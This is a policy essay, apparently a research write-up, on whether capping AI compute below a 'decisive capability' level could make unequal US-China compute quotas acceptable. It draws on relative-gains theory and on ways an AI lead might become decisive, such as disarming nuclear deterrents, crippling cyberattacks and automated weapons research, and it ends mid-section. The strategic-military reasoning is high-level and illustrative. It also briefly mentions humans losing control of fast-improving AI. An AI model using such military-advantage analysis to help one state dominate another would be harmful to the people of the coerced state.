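# Capping AI compute below decisive capability to make unequal national quotas acceptable

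## The proposal and the fear it answers

A compute treaty is an agreement between states to limit compute, meaning the computing power used to train and run AI systems and the chips that supply it. The United States and China hold more compute than any other country. A treaty based on current holdings would give the United States several times China's allowance, so China would have an obvious reason to refuse. One reply is to set both limits too low for either country to build AI strong enough to defeat or coerce the other. It should then matter much less which of them has more compute.

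This reply is attractive because negotiators could skip the fight over equal quotas, which might otherwise prevent a treaty. But it depends on several separate claims, some much easier to accept than others.

### What a treaty would limit

Building an AI model takes compute, data, training methods and people who know how to combine them. Data and methods are easy to copy, and researchers change jobs, but chips are physical objects that come from very few places. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Large collections of chips are also conspicuous, so inspectors can look for them in a way they can't look for ideas. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the leading system of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, as 200,000 chips that cost $7 billion and needed as much power as 250,000 households.

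Some chips get past export controls. RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) recounts how TSMC made about three million chip dies for the Chinese company Huawei through a proxy customer, in breach of American rules. RAND equates their computing power to that of about one million H100s. The H100 is an AI chip from the American company Nvidia that analysts use as a yardstick. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts other chips into "H100-equivalents" by dividing their peak low-precision operations per second by the H100's.

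H100-equivalents measure how much computing a country could do at any moment. Researchers measure the size of a single training run, in which a model learns from data, in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The total is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed the run achieves, times the run's length in seconds. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so 100,000 of them running at 40% of full speed for 100 days carry out about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

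A treaty could limit either of two quantities. A training cap limits the compute that may go into any one AI model, and a stock cap limits the total compute a state may own or operate. Suppose a training cap of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP applies to two states, the first with 100,000 H100s and the second with a million. The first state needs 100 days to train the largest model the treaty allows. The second can train one such model in ten days, or ten at once in 100 days, but it may not train a larger one.

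RAND makes the same distinction by comparing compute to factory production lines. A firm with few lines can still build one flagship product, but it can't build many products or serve a large market. RAND uses this to explain why China trains competitive models with far less total compute. The distinction also means the two caps would restrict different activities. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers. A training cap could therefore halt the largest runs without affecting most of the world's chips, while a stock cap would count all of them.

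Stock caps also raise an accounting problem, because most leading developers rent the chips they train on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database of who holds the world's AI chips, tracks ownership rather than use. If a Chinese company rents American-owned chips in a third country, the treaty has to state whose quota (the amount of compute it allows a state) they fall under. The wording "own or operate" could count them under both countries' quotas.

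### The present balance

Estimates of the two countries' shares differ mostly because analysts count different things. RAND's May 2025 figures cover total capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers chips that companies owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and foreign capacity that Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the most recent figure, from October 2026, and uses customs records and production data to work out where AI compute has ended up since 2022, including chips that China makes itself.

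| Estimate | United States | China | Ratio (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*: performance of systems in a dataset of 500, April 2025 | about 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| RAND: total capacity, May 2025 | 77% | 12% | 6.4 to 1 |
| Epoch AI: chips owned, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies only) | just over 5% | about 14 to 1 |
| Epoch AI: compute delivered since 2022, October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 7 to 1 |

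None of these figures is an exact measure of the compute each country is running today. The October figure adds up chip deliveries, including chips that may no longer be in use. RAND writes that the United States has "roughly 10 times more" compute, but its percentages don't support that. Chinese holdings are especially uncertain, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese data in their own comparison as a lower bound.

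Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's stock. Adding it to the 5% that Chinese companies visibly own gives China about 8%, and using the top of the range gives about 12%. Even at 12%, the five American companies alone would hold nearly six times as much. The uncertainty could cut the ratio by half or more, but I don't see how these numbers could put the two countries close to level.

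The choice of unit and baseline date also matters. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the October data, gives China about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because Chinese buyers rely more on weaker chips. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a treaty with a baseline one year earlier would allow less than a third as much total compute. National shares may be changing too. 何 puts the American share of newly acquired compute at 78% for the first half of 2026, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia this year.

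If the October shares roughly match actual holdings, the United States has 72 units and China has 10. A freeze keeps the compute ratio, one state's quota divided by the other's, at 7.2. Halving both holdings leaves 36 and 5, which is the same ratio. To reach equality at China's level, the United States would have to give up 62 of its 72 units, or 86%. Equality at the American level would require the United States to add nothing while China increased its holdings about sevenfold, with chips that Washington currently tries to keep from it. Any cap that takes existing holdings as its baseline is therefore unequal, and China could fairly object that the baseline is partly a product of American export controls.

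### Absolute and relative gains

An unequal treaty can leave both sides better off. Suppose states A and B each start with resources worth 100, and a treaty would raise A to 130 and B to 110. B's absolute gain would be 10, but its relative gain, which is its own gain minus A's, would be −20.

If B cares only about its absolute gain, it signs. If both states care only about the difference between them, no deal can please both, because any improvement in one's relative position is an equal loss for the other. Most cases presumably lie between these two. A's new lead is 20 points and B's own gain is 10, so B refuses if it counts each point of that lead as a loss of more than half a point.

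The size of the fraction should depend on what A can do with the extra 20. If A can buy an army that would defeat B, B has a strong reason to turn down its own 10. If A can only buy opera houses, B can take the money and ignore the gap. The political scientist Robert Powell built a formal model around this idea in 1991.

States in a compute treaty would all gain from a slower and safer AI race, but those with smaller quotas would worry about what a state with a larger quota could do with its lead. The proposal leaves that lead in place and tries to reduce how much of it could be used against them, by capping all compute below the level that gives decisive capability.

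### The argument in four premises

Three terms make the proposal more exact. A decisive edge is an advantage large enough for one state to impose its will on the other, by force, threat or economic weight, despite resistance. The decisive level is the AI capability from which a lead over the rival could give such an edge. The ceiling is the highest AI capability that a set of caps allows either state to reach. The proposal is to put the ceiling below the decisive level, and the argument for it runs:

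1. A state fears its rival's larger gain because of what the rival could use that gain to do.
2. Below some level of AI capability, no lead that the treaty permits gives either state a decisive edge.
3. Governments can locate that level in advance and express it as a limit on compute.
4. Both governments believe this, and expect it to stay true.

If all four hold, the compute ratio matters little, and a state could accept the smaller quota. A larger quota would still be worth having for medicine, industry and exports, so China might well bargain hard over it, but the bargaining would be about money and growth rather than survival.

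The premises need quite different kinds of support. The first is about what motivates governments. A low cap on compute does nothing to satisfy a government that wants to be ahead for the sake of status.

The second claim is about weapons and economies, and it has to cover the number of AI systems as well as their quality. Under a common training cap, a state with seven times the stock of compute could run roughly seven times as many copies of an equally good model. RAND compares AI systems to virtual employees and argues that America's real advantage is its capacity to deploy them at scale. If that is right, a training cap is probably not enough by itself, and the proposal would also have to specify a cap on stocks of compute.

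The third premise turns a judgement about power into a number that inspectors can check. Published proposals name such numbers, but justifying one is much harder than naming it. The fourth concerns whether governments believe the ceiling is safe, and a treaty needs both to believe it at the same time. Even a safe ceiling will not reassure a government that doubts it, or one that expects better training methods to draw more capability from the same compute in a few years.

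### Where the two governments stand

As of late November 2026, the United States and China had no cap of either kind in force between them, but they had agreed to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September, after a summit in Washington, with the next exchange due by November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not imply a focus on especially powerful systems. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) compares the two governments' statements. Beijing's calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

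In the following weeks, experts who spoke to Voice of America for *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two sides might set up a way to notify each other of incidents, but did not expect them to discuss comprehensive AI governance. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. On 10 November the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, listed what Washington wanted from the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the list consisted of shared practices for testing models before release, human control of the technology, and the incident channel, and did not include limits on compute.

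Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that hours earlier, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation". But on Fox News the same day, he said that he and Xi both favoured safety rules and planned to work together on "reasonable" ones, according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*. It is hard to know how much weight to give either remark.

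The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the thaw. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Washington was still trying to limit China's compute without China's consent and without accepting any limit on American compute in return.

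## When one state's larger gain threatens another

The proposal's first premise is that a state fears its rival's larger gain because of what the rival could do with it. If so, a treaty that limits what the rival can do with its gain should reduce that fear. But a low ceiling won't help much if governments simply dislike falling behind. International relations scholars debated this question through the 1980s and early 1990s, mostly in the context of trade and alliances.

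### Who gains more

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz started from what political scientists call anarchy, a condition in which no world government protects states or enforces their promises to each other. He argued that under anarchy, an insecure state considering a profitable deal has to ask who will gain more, rather than whether both will gain. If the gains split two to one, the state with the larger share might use it to damage or destroy the other. This is close to the first premise, because Waltz's insecure state worries about how its partner will use new capabilities.

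Joseph Grieco made a stronger claim in his 1988 article *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*. He held that a state's fundamental goal in any relationship is to stop others from improving their relative capabilities, and that it will give up large absolute gains if it believes its partners are gaining more. He expressed the idea as a utility function, a formula for how much a state values an outcome:

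U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. In the example from the previous section, A gained 30 and B gained 10, so B's utility is 10 − 20k, which is negative when k exceeds one half. Grieco believed k was above zero in every relationship, even between allies. He expected it to be larger between long-standing adversaries, and larger where states could easily convert their gains into other kinds of power.

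Lieshout (1992) pointed out in *Neo-institutional realism* that the formula permits some deals that Grieco's verbal rule forbids. In his example, one state gains 25 and its partner gains 60. Under the verbal rule, the state refuses because its partner gains 35 more. Under the formula with k at 0.7, its utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it accepts. With k at 0.72, it would refuse. The formula therefore predicts very little until someone explains what determines k.

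Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what happens if the states don't cooperate. A state may hate that an ally gains far more from their alliance, but still join if the alliance saves it from certain destruction.

The same correction applies to compute. A freeze would hold the compute ratio at about 7.2, but without a treaty the ratio would probably change. The Taiwanese report on Epoch AI's October data suggests that the American share has recently been growing. The Chinese government might regard a freeze as a relative gain if it expected that growth to continue, but would regard it as a loss if it expected Huawei to catch up within a few years.

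### The same preferences with a different cost of war

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, tried to explain why states worry about relative gains. Structural realists, who were pessimistic about cooperation, assumed that states care mostly about relative gains, while their opponents, the neoliberal institutionalists, assumed that absolute gains mostly matter to them. Powell instead gave states a single set of preferences and varied their circumstances.

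The teaching essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025) compares this with how economists treat firms. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm in a crowded market both want profit, and they explain the firms' different behavior by the markets they operate in.

Powell's model has two states and two periods. Each state wants as much as possible for itself and places no value on the other's losses. In the first period, the states decide whether to cooperate, and cooperation may benefit one more than the other. Either state can then attack, and a state that gained more from cooperation can use that advantage against the other. Fighting itself causes losses. If neither attacks, they continue peacefully into the second period.

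A state deciding whether to cooperate has to consider whether either state would later choose to attack. Suppose states A and B start with 100 each, and a treaty would raise A to 130 and B to 110. Suppose also that A's lead would give it a 70% chance of winning a war in which the winner takes all 240.

If war reduces each side's payoff by 60, attacking is worth 0.7 × 240 − 60 = 108 to A on average. This is less than the 130 A already has, so A keeps the peace. B keeps its 110 and should sign.

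If fighting takes only 20 from each side, attacking is worth 148 to A, so A attacks. B can then expect 0.3 × 240 − 20 = 52. B should refuse the treaty, because without it both sides would stay at peace with 100 each. They would be evenly matched, and war would be worth only 80 to either.

B has the same preferences in both cases. It compares its own 110 or 52 with the 100 it would have without a treaty, and gives no weight to A's total. But an observer who saw B accept the deal in one case and reject it in the other could easily conclude that B had started to care about relative gains, and that k in Grieco's formula had risen above one half. Powell attributes the change to the cost of war, which makes k something to explain rather than assume.

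This is the theoretical basis for a low ceiling on AI capability, although the ceiling would change a different part of the calculation. It could reduce how much A's lead adds to A's chance of winning, but it wouldn't make an invasion or a missile strike more expensive. If the lead gave A a 55% chance instead of 70%, a war that cost 20 would be worth 0.55 × 240 − 20 = 112 to A. That is less than the 130 A has in peace, so B could sign.

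Powell's approach also exposes a weakness in a common argument for optimism. That argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither cheated. In the essay's version, each player loses 5 if both cheat and 1 if both cooperate. Over three rounds, each loses 15 if both always cheat but only 3 if both always cooperate, so players who expect to meet again have a reason to cooperate. But according to the essay, there may be no later round if one player can eliminate the other. A state that promises to answer cheating with its own build-up has to survive long enough to carry it out.

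### Paying off a stronger rival

Governments would usually rather concede something than fight a war they expect to lose. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) analyses this with a model in which two states bargain over territory and either can attack instead of accepting an offer or making a new one.

Let q be a state's present share of the territory, p its chance of winning all of it in a war, and c its cost of fighting, measured as a fraction of the territory's value. For a state that judges gambles by their average result, war is worth p − c, and it is willing to fight only if p − c is greater than q. A state with 60% of the territory, a 65% chance of winning and a cost of 10% can expect 55% from war, so it does not fight. If its chance of winning rises to 90%, it can expect 80%, which is more than its present share.

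If the weaker state knows these numbers, it offers 80% and avoids the war. War becomes a risk when it doesn't know how bad its rival thinks fighting would be. A larger offer is more likely to keep the peace but may give away more than the rival would have accepted, so the weaker state often does best by accepting some risk of war.

The earlier treaty example looks different when B can make concessions. B would offer A just enough to make attacking no better than peace:

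| Cost of war to each side | What war is worth to A | What B concedes | What B keeps | Does B sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 108 | 0 | 110 | Yes |
| 30 | 138 | 8 | 102 | Yes |
| 20 | 148 | 18 | 92 | No |

A's larger gain can therefore hurt B even if A never attacks. In the middle row, B still signs a treaty that it knows will expose it to threats, because its own gain of 10 is more than A can extract. A ceiling can leave some military uses of a lead in place, as long as it keeps the expected concessions smaller than the benefits of the treaty.

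Powell used this model to challenge two older theories about whether war is least likely when power is even or when one side is much stronger. In his model, there is no risk of war when the distribution of power roughly matches the distribution of benefits, and the risk generally rises as the mismatch grows. A state with a tenth of the power and a tenth of the benefits, for example, has little to gain by fighting.

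A seven-to-one compute ratio is therefore not dangerous just because it is unequal, and equal quotas wouldn't necessarily be safe. If the United States now has the larger share of whatever the two countries dispute, and equal quotas made China equally powerful, China would have grounds to demand a larger share.

Powell warned that his model makes a simplifying assumption: the terms of an agreement don't affect the distribution of power, so a state that wins territory doesn't become stronger. He noted another scholar's argument that shifts in power caused by agreements may be an important cause of war. This matters for compute, which is valuable in itself and may also be a source of military and economic power. A state with a larger quota could use it to get better terms in the next negotiation, and then use those terms to get more compute. The proposal in effect assumes that quotas below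 the ceiling would barely affect the distribution of power.

### Two rivals and the cost of deterrence

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more than two competitors. The United States and China are close to the two-state case, where the problem is worst.

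Suppose a state gains 10 from a deal in which its partner gains 20. If the partner is its only rival, the state falls behind by 10. If it also has two other rivals, which gain nothing, its three rivals gain an average of 6.7, so the state moves ahead of their average. Turning down the deal would stop its partner from pulling ahead, but the state would give up its own gain on the other two.

The United States and China together account for about 82% of the compute delivered since 2022, so the two-state case is a fair approximation. Including other countries might not do much to ease the worry about unequal gains. Outsiders miss the gains from a trade deal, but a compute cap restrains its members, so outsiders with no cap could catch up with both of them.

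Snidal also found that concern for relative gains matters much less if the absolute payoffs don't already form a prisoner's dilemma. Whether they do in an AI race depends on how dangerous each government thinks unrestrained AI is. Governments are in a prisoner's dilemma if each would most like to race while its rival holds back, but a government that thinks even a race it wins would be too dangerous should prefer to keep to the cap as long as its rival does. So a shared fear of AI could make an unequal treaty easier to reach, wherever the cap is set.

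In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) restated the problem for states that decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. In his model, states use arms to deter attacks and seize territory, and arms also influence how they settle other disputes. The states can cooperate by limiting military competition, but only up to what Fearon calls a "war constraint".

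Arms also create a feedback loop. Money spent on deterrence makes peace less valuable to the state that spends it, which makes attacking relatively more attractive. Its rival then has to arm more heavily to deter it, and that spending has the same effect on the rival. Unlike the security dilemma, the usual explanation for arms races, Fearon's loop doesn't depend on uncertainty about other states' aims. In the security dilemma, states that only want to keep what they have still arm, because they can't be sure that others want the same.

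The loop is a reason to expect that a compute cap could make peace more valuable to both sides, including the one with the smaller quota, if it saved them the cost of a military AI race. But the war constraint implies that negotiators can't keep lowering the limits without considering whether one side would then do better to attack.

Powell (2006) described another way in which the expense of deterrence can lead to war. A state that wants nothing from its rival could still attack if it expected deterring that rival to become more expensive than removing the danger. This gives the state with the larger quota a reason to want a ceiling too, since its weaker rival might otherwise strike before the lead grows.

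How low the ceiling needs to be depends partly on how much AI favours attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose their level of arms and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because attacks are difficult and it takes few arms to deter them. As the advantage shifts towards offence, their welfare falls and then rises. If AI strongly favours attackers, a ceiling that removes only part of that advantage could therefore leave both states worse off in this model. This would be an argument for a very low ceiling over a moderate one.

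### Reasons other than force

Powell's 1991 model shows that the threat of force is enough to make states act as if they cared about relative gains, but it doesn't rule out other causes. In an exchange titled *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco called the model constructive but complained that it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Powell replied by discussing the value of different assumptions about preferences and constraints.

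At least four other reasons to object to an unequal compute treaty seem plausible. A low ceiling would partly reduce a rival's leverage short of war and delay the use of gains a state saves up during the treaty. It would not address concerns about status, and it could make domestic politics harder.

#### Leverage short of war

A state with a large lead in AI could put pressure on its rival without threatening war. It might withhold chips or cloud services, undercut the rival's industries, or offer third countries better AI systems in return for political support. Fearon similarly assumes that arms affect how disputes are settled, which implies that a military lead is useful in peacetime.

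The definition of a decisive edge includes economic weight, so a correctly placed ceiling would rule out pressure strong enough for one state to impose its will on the other, but not the kind that gets a state slightly better terms in a tariff negotiation. A supporter of the proposal could reply that states sign agreements with stronger partners all the time. In the middle row of the table, B likewise signs as long as it loses less from the pressure than it gains from the treaty.

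That reply works better for some caps than for others. A training cap doesn't limit how many copies of its models a country can run and sell, and economic leverage may depend mostly on that number. Even with a stock cap, the state with the larger quota would have more AI labour to sell, so its rival would have a reason to bargain over the ratio between their quotas.

The essay on absolute and relative gains gives another reason to expect hard bargaining, drawn from the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner. When two states divide something they both want, a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other, whatever benefits follow from the agreement. The essay's example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed a status quo that China had largely imposed. The essay counts this as a relative loss for India, despite the goodwill that followed. India still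 made the agreement, so an unfavourable division is not always a reason to refuse.

#### Status

A government may want an equal quota because it sees its country as an equal, regardless of what the extra compute could do. This case fits Grieco's formula best, with k staying high even when the gap has no military use. Lowering the ceiling doesn't change the ratio between the quotas, and a treaty might even make the inequality more humiliating by putting it in writing.

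Negotiators might be able to address this through wording. Both states could accept the same training cap, which is an equal rule even if one of them has far more chips. They could also agree to cut their stocks by the same percentage, which would sound fair but leave the ratio at 7.2. Neither would satisfy a government that wanted actual parity. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a government that demands parity is concerned about status or is using the language of status to get more compute.

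#### Domestic politics

Grieco, Powell and Fearon all treat the state as a single decision-maker. Lieshout calls the focus on states a methodological choice, and it is a reasonable one for studying war. But a leader who is satisfied with a treaty still has to get it accepted at home. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so just over a third of them can block it.

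Opponents in the state with the smaller quota need only quote the ratio. Supporters there have to explain why a seven-to-one disadvantage is harmless below a certain level of capability, which is much harder. In the state with the larger quota, opponents would probably talk about lost investment and idle data centres. A lower ceiling strengthens their case because it rules out more of what AI companies want to build. Lowering the ceiling does most to reassure China, but it could also lose the treaty votes in Washington. Governments could compensate the companies, but that would require a separate bargain.

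#### Gains saved for later

Treaties expire, and states withdraw from them. During the treaty, the state with the larger quota can earn more from AI, train more engineers and collect more data about how its systems perform. It also keeps its larger stock of chips. A low ceiling stops it from turning these advantages into much more capable AI until the treaty ends, but it then starts the race to build such AI with a lead.

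Suppose a treaty limits only the size of training runs, and the United States still has 7.2 times as much compute as China when the treaty ends. If both countries then use all their compute with equal efficiency, a run that takes the United States 100 days would take China 720. An American promise not to exploit this advantage would have limited value, because nobody could enforce it.

One reply is that governments care less about distant losses, which Lieshout describes as a standard assumption in models of cooperation. If a government discounts the future by 10% a year, a loss of 100 in ten years counts as about 35 today. A government may well discount lost export revenue this way, but it seems less likely to discount the risk of being conquered. Officials who expect the treaty to collapse within two years would hardly discount the loss at all.

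A stock cap would deal with the problem more directly, but only partly. If both countries halved their stocks, the same run would take the United States 200 days and China 1,440. China would have twice as long to notice the American run and respond before the run ended. But if China's only response were to start the same run on the same day, it would finish 1,240 days after the United States instead of 620.

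## What would make an AI lead decisive

The earlier example assumed that state A's lead gave it a 70% chance of winning a war. Applying the example to AI requires an explanation of how better software becomes power over another country, and how large a lead that would take.

### How much power counts as decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for an advantage that would let one actor achieve "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines it as the ability to get the outcomes one prefers across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A compute treaty has to rule out lesser advantages too. China would have good reason to refuse a quota that let the United States dictate to it for five years, even if the United States couldn't dictate to India and later lost its lead.

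*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the narrower term "decisive military advantage" for the advantage that artificial superintelligence might give a state over others that lack it. Artificial superintelligence is an AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A decisive edge, as defined earlier, also includes economic pressure. It applies to a single rival and can be temporary.

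The hard part of that definition is "impose its will". Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to get the governments it wanted there. Whether an advantage is decisive therefore depends on what the stronger state demands and how much it will sacrifice to get it.

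The demands that matter most for a treaty are those a state would normally go to war to resist, such as giving up its independence or its political system. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* uses a test of this kind, counting China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party has been ousted or the country is no longer a great power. It also notes that no discrete threshold exists, so any exact cut-off is partly a judgement.

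### Two conditions for a military advantage

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage only if it caused an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability and undermined existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones.

A decisive lead requires a leap in capability because military advantage is relative. If each improvement in AI made an army only slightly stronger, other states could run their own AI projects and stay roughly level. They would also have time to interfere. A state that saw early that its rival's project would end in dominance could threaten or attack the data centres before the project was finished.

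Katzke and Futerman argue that people who want the United States to race for superintelligence have to assume it will meet these conditions, and that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. They don't themselves claim that superintelligence will meet the conditions.

What counts as rapid depends on how quickly the rival can respond. If AI takes over AI research and makes it ten times faster, a six-month lead is equivalent to five years of research at the previous pace. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI progress accelerates sharply.

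### Level, gap and quantity

An AI lead involves three things that people often don't separate. The level is how capable the best AI system is. The gap is the difference in capability between the two states' best systems. The quantity is the number of copies each state can run.

If the United States and China had equally good models, the United States could still run about seven times as many copies with its present compute. If the United States had a better model that needed much more compute to run, it might run fewer copies than China.

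Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the gap between rivals may matter more than the level the leader reaches. They find it plausible that no single step in capability gives a decisive advantage. If capability levels are numbered from 1 upwards, AI at level 30 might be decisive against a rival at level 15 but not against one only slightly behind. A country with very advanced AI could then defeat one that had only today's AI and still have no decisive advantage over its closest competitor. Supporters of racing, they write, seem instead to imagine some level N at which AI gives a decisive advantage over everyone below it, including a rival at level N − 1.

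They also give reasons a large gap might be hard to open. Scaling up compute and data brings diminishing returns, so it may be easier to catch up than to push ahead. A competitor can also train its model on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. They rate AI companies' security at 2 or 3 on a five-step scale, where 5 means protection against the most capable governments. A rival that could do none of this might still resort to sabotage or missiles.

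They accept that these reasons are inconclusive, because AI could improve its own training methods fast enough to stay ahead of imitators, and companies could improve their security. They add that such fast progress would make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no government would hold the advantage. That risk lowers the chance that one state comes to dominate the other, but neither government would find it reassuring.

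The two views imply different ceilings. If level N is decisive against everyone below it, the ceiling has to be below N. If a decisive edge instead requires a certain gap, the decisive level depends on the weaker state's level. Suppose the gap is 15 levels and the weaker state is at level 10. A ceiling of 24 is then low enough, because the leader can get at most 14 levels ahead. Once the weaker state reaches level 15, the ceiling can rise to 29. These numbers are a simplification, since nobody has a scale on which 15 levels always mean the same thing.

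A large lead in AI does not by itself give a country power over another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage as a separate challenge from getting the lead. People have proposed at least four ways to do it.

### Disarming a nuclear deterrent

Katzke and Futerman suggest that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so. An AI lead would change that only if it removed almost all of China's ability to retaliate.

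Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report worries that AI could make a lead decisive by locating an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that they could be destroyed, or by making a leak-proof missile defence possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that autonomous weapons could knock out command systems, or the nuclear weapons themselves, especially quickly.

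An attacker would need near-perfect success to avoid retaliation. Suppose a state has 100 warheads that can reach its attacker. A first strike destroys 95 of them, and missile defences have a 90% chance of stopping each of the other five. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. To bring this below 1%, the defences would need about a 99.8% chance of stopping each warhead. The attacker would also have to trust these figures without ever having tested the whole plan.

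The defender can also respond. If it builds another 100 warheads and the attacker still destroys 95%, ten survive and the chance that at least one gets through rises to 65%. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts at disarmament and thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), which discusses the problem from the American side, is less confident. Governments are generally very slow to change their strategic defences. If AI speeds up science, an adversary might find new weaknesses faster than the defender can fix them. Constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, but it might also start a destabilising arms race.

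A commentary from LawAI argues that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of an AI race will not "rule the world", and that if AI does challenge deterrence, the danger is grave whoever wins. The first claim seems right about conquest but is less convincing about economic pressure, because a state can hardly threaten nuclear war whenever its rival's economy grows faster.

On this route, a gap in AI quality probably matters more than the quantity of AI, since a state with equally good AI could find and fix the weak points in its own forces. The AI might also be quite narrow. A system that detects submarines in sensor data doesn't need to be able to write software or run a company, so a ceiling on general capability might not restrict it.

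### A crippling cyberattack

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists cyberwarfare that completely disables a rival's ability to retaliate as a possible source of a decisive advantage. The attacker would have to get into many separate systems undetected, keep its access until the day of the attack, and then disable enough of them at once. It would then have to exploit the paralysis before the victim recovered, because shutting down a power grid for a week does great damage but doesn't by itself make a government surrender.

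Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that there have been rather few very high-impact cyberattacks, even in wars involving leading cyber powers. This gives some reason to doubt that cyberattacks could make an AI lead decisive. But the record comes largely from human hackers, who are scarce. A state with millions of capable AI hackers could search far more of its rival's software for flaws, so past restraint or failure may be a poor guide.

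Defenders can also use AI to search for bugs, and a well-resourced project might have enough AI systems fixing them to become quite resistant to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard the balance between attack and defence as unknown, and it matters for the treaty. If AI mostly helps defenders, a state with a smaller quota could perhaps protect its most important systems and leave the rest exposed. If AI mostly helps attackers, the state that can run fewer copies might be vulnerable even if its models are equally good.

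Uncertainty could itself be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. The attacker might also overestimate what its hidden access would achieve. A ceiling would have to be low enough to prevent the attack from working, and both sides would find this hard to confirm in peacetime.

### Automated weapons research

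AI that can do scientific research could design weapons that a rival could not counter. Rendall and colleagues quote an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if AI scaling continues without an agreement to slow down. At that pace, a one-year lead would equal ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

A ten-year lead in weapon designs does not guarantee a ten-year lead in weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics, including Fearon in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), who object that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production. If a new missile system takes four years of research and six of testing and manufacture, AI that makes the research ten times faster cuts the total from ten years to 6.4. Even infinitely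 fast research would cut it only to six.

The time needed to manufacture a new weapon gives the rival a chance to copy the design, steal it or prepare a defence. This delay matters less for weapons that need little manufacturing. Rendall and colleagues mention new biological weapons as an example of how AI might favour attackers. But a pathogen is a poor way to impose one's will on a nuclear-armed state unless the attacker can protect its own population and prevent retaliation.

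Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, so AI may not speed up weapons production much in the near term.

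If robots become good enough to build and run factories, this protection disappears. The state with more compute could then run more AI researchers and also direct more robots.

### Outgrowing the rival

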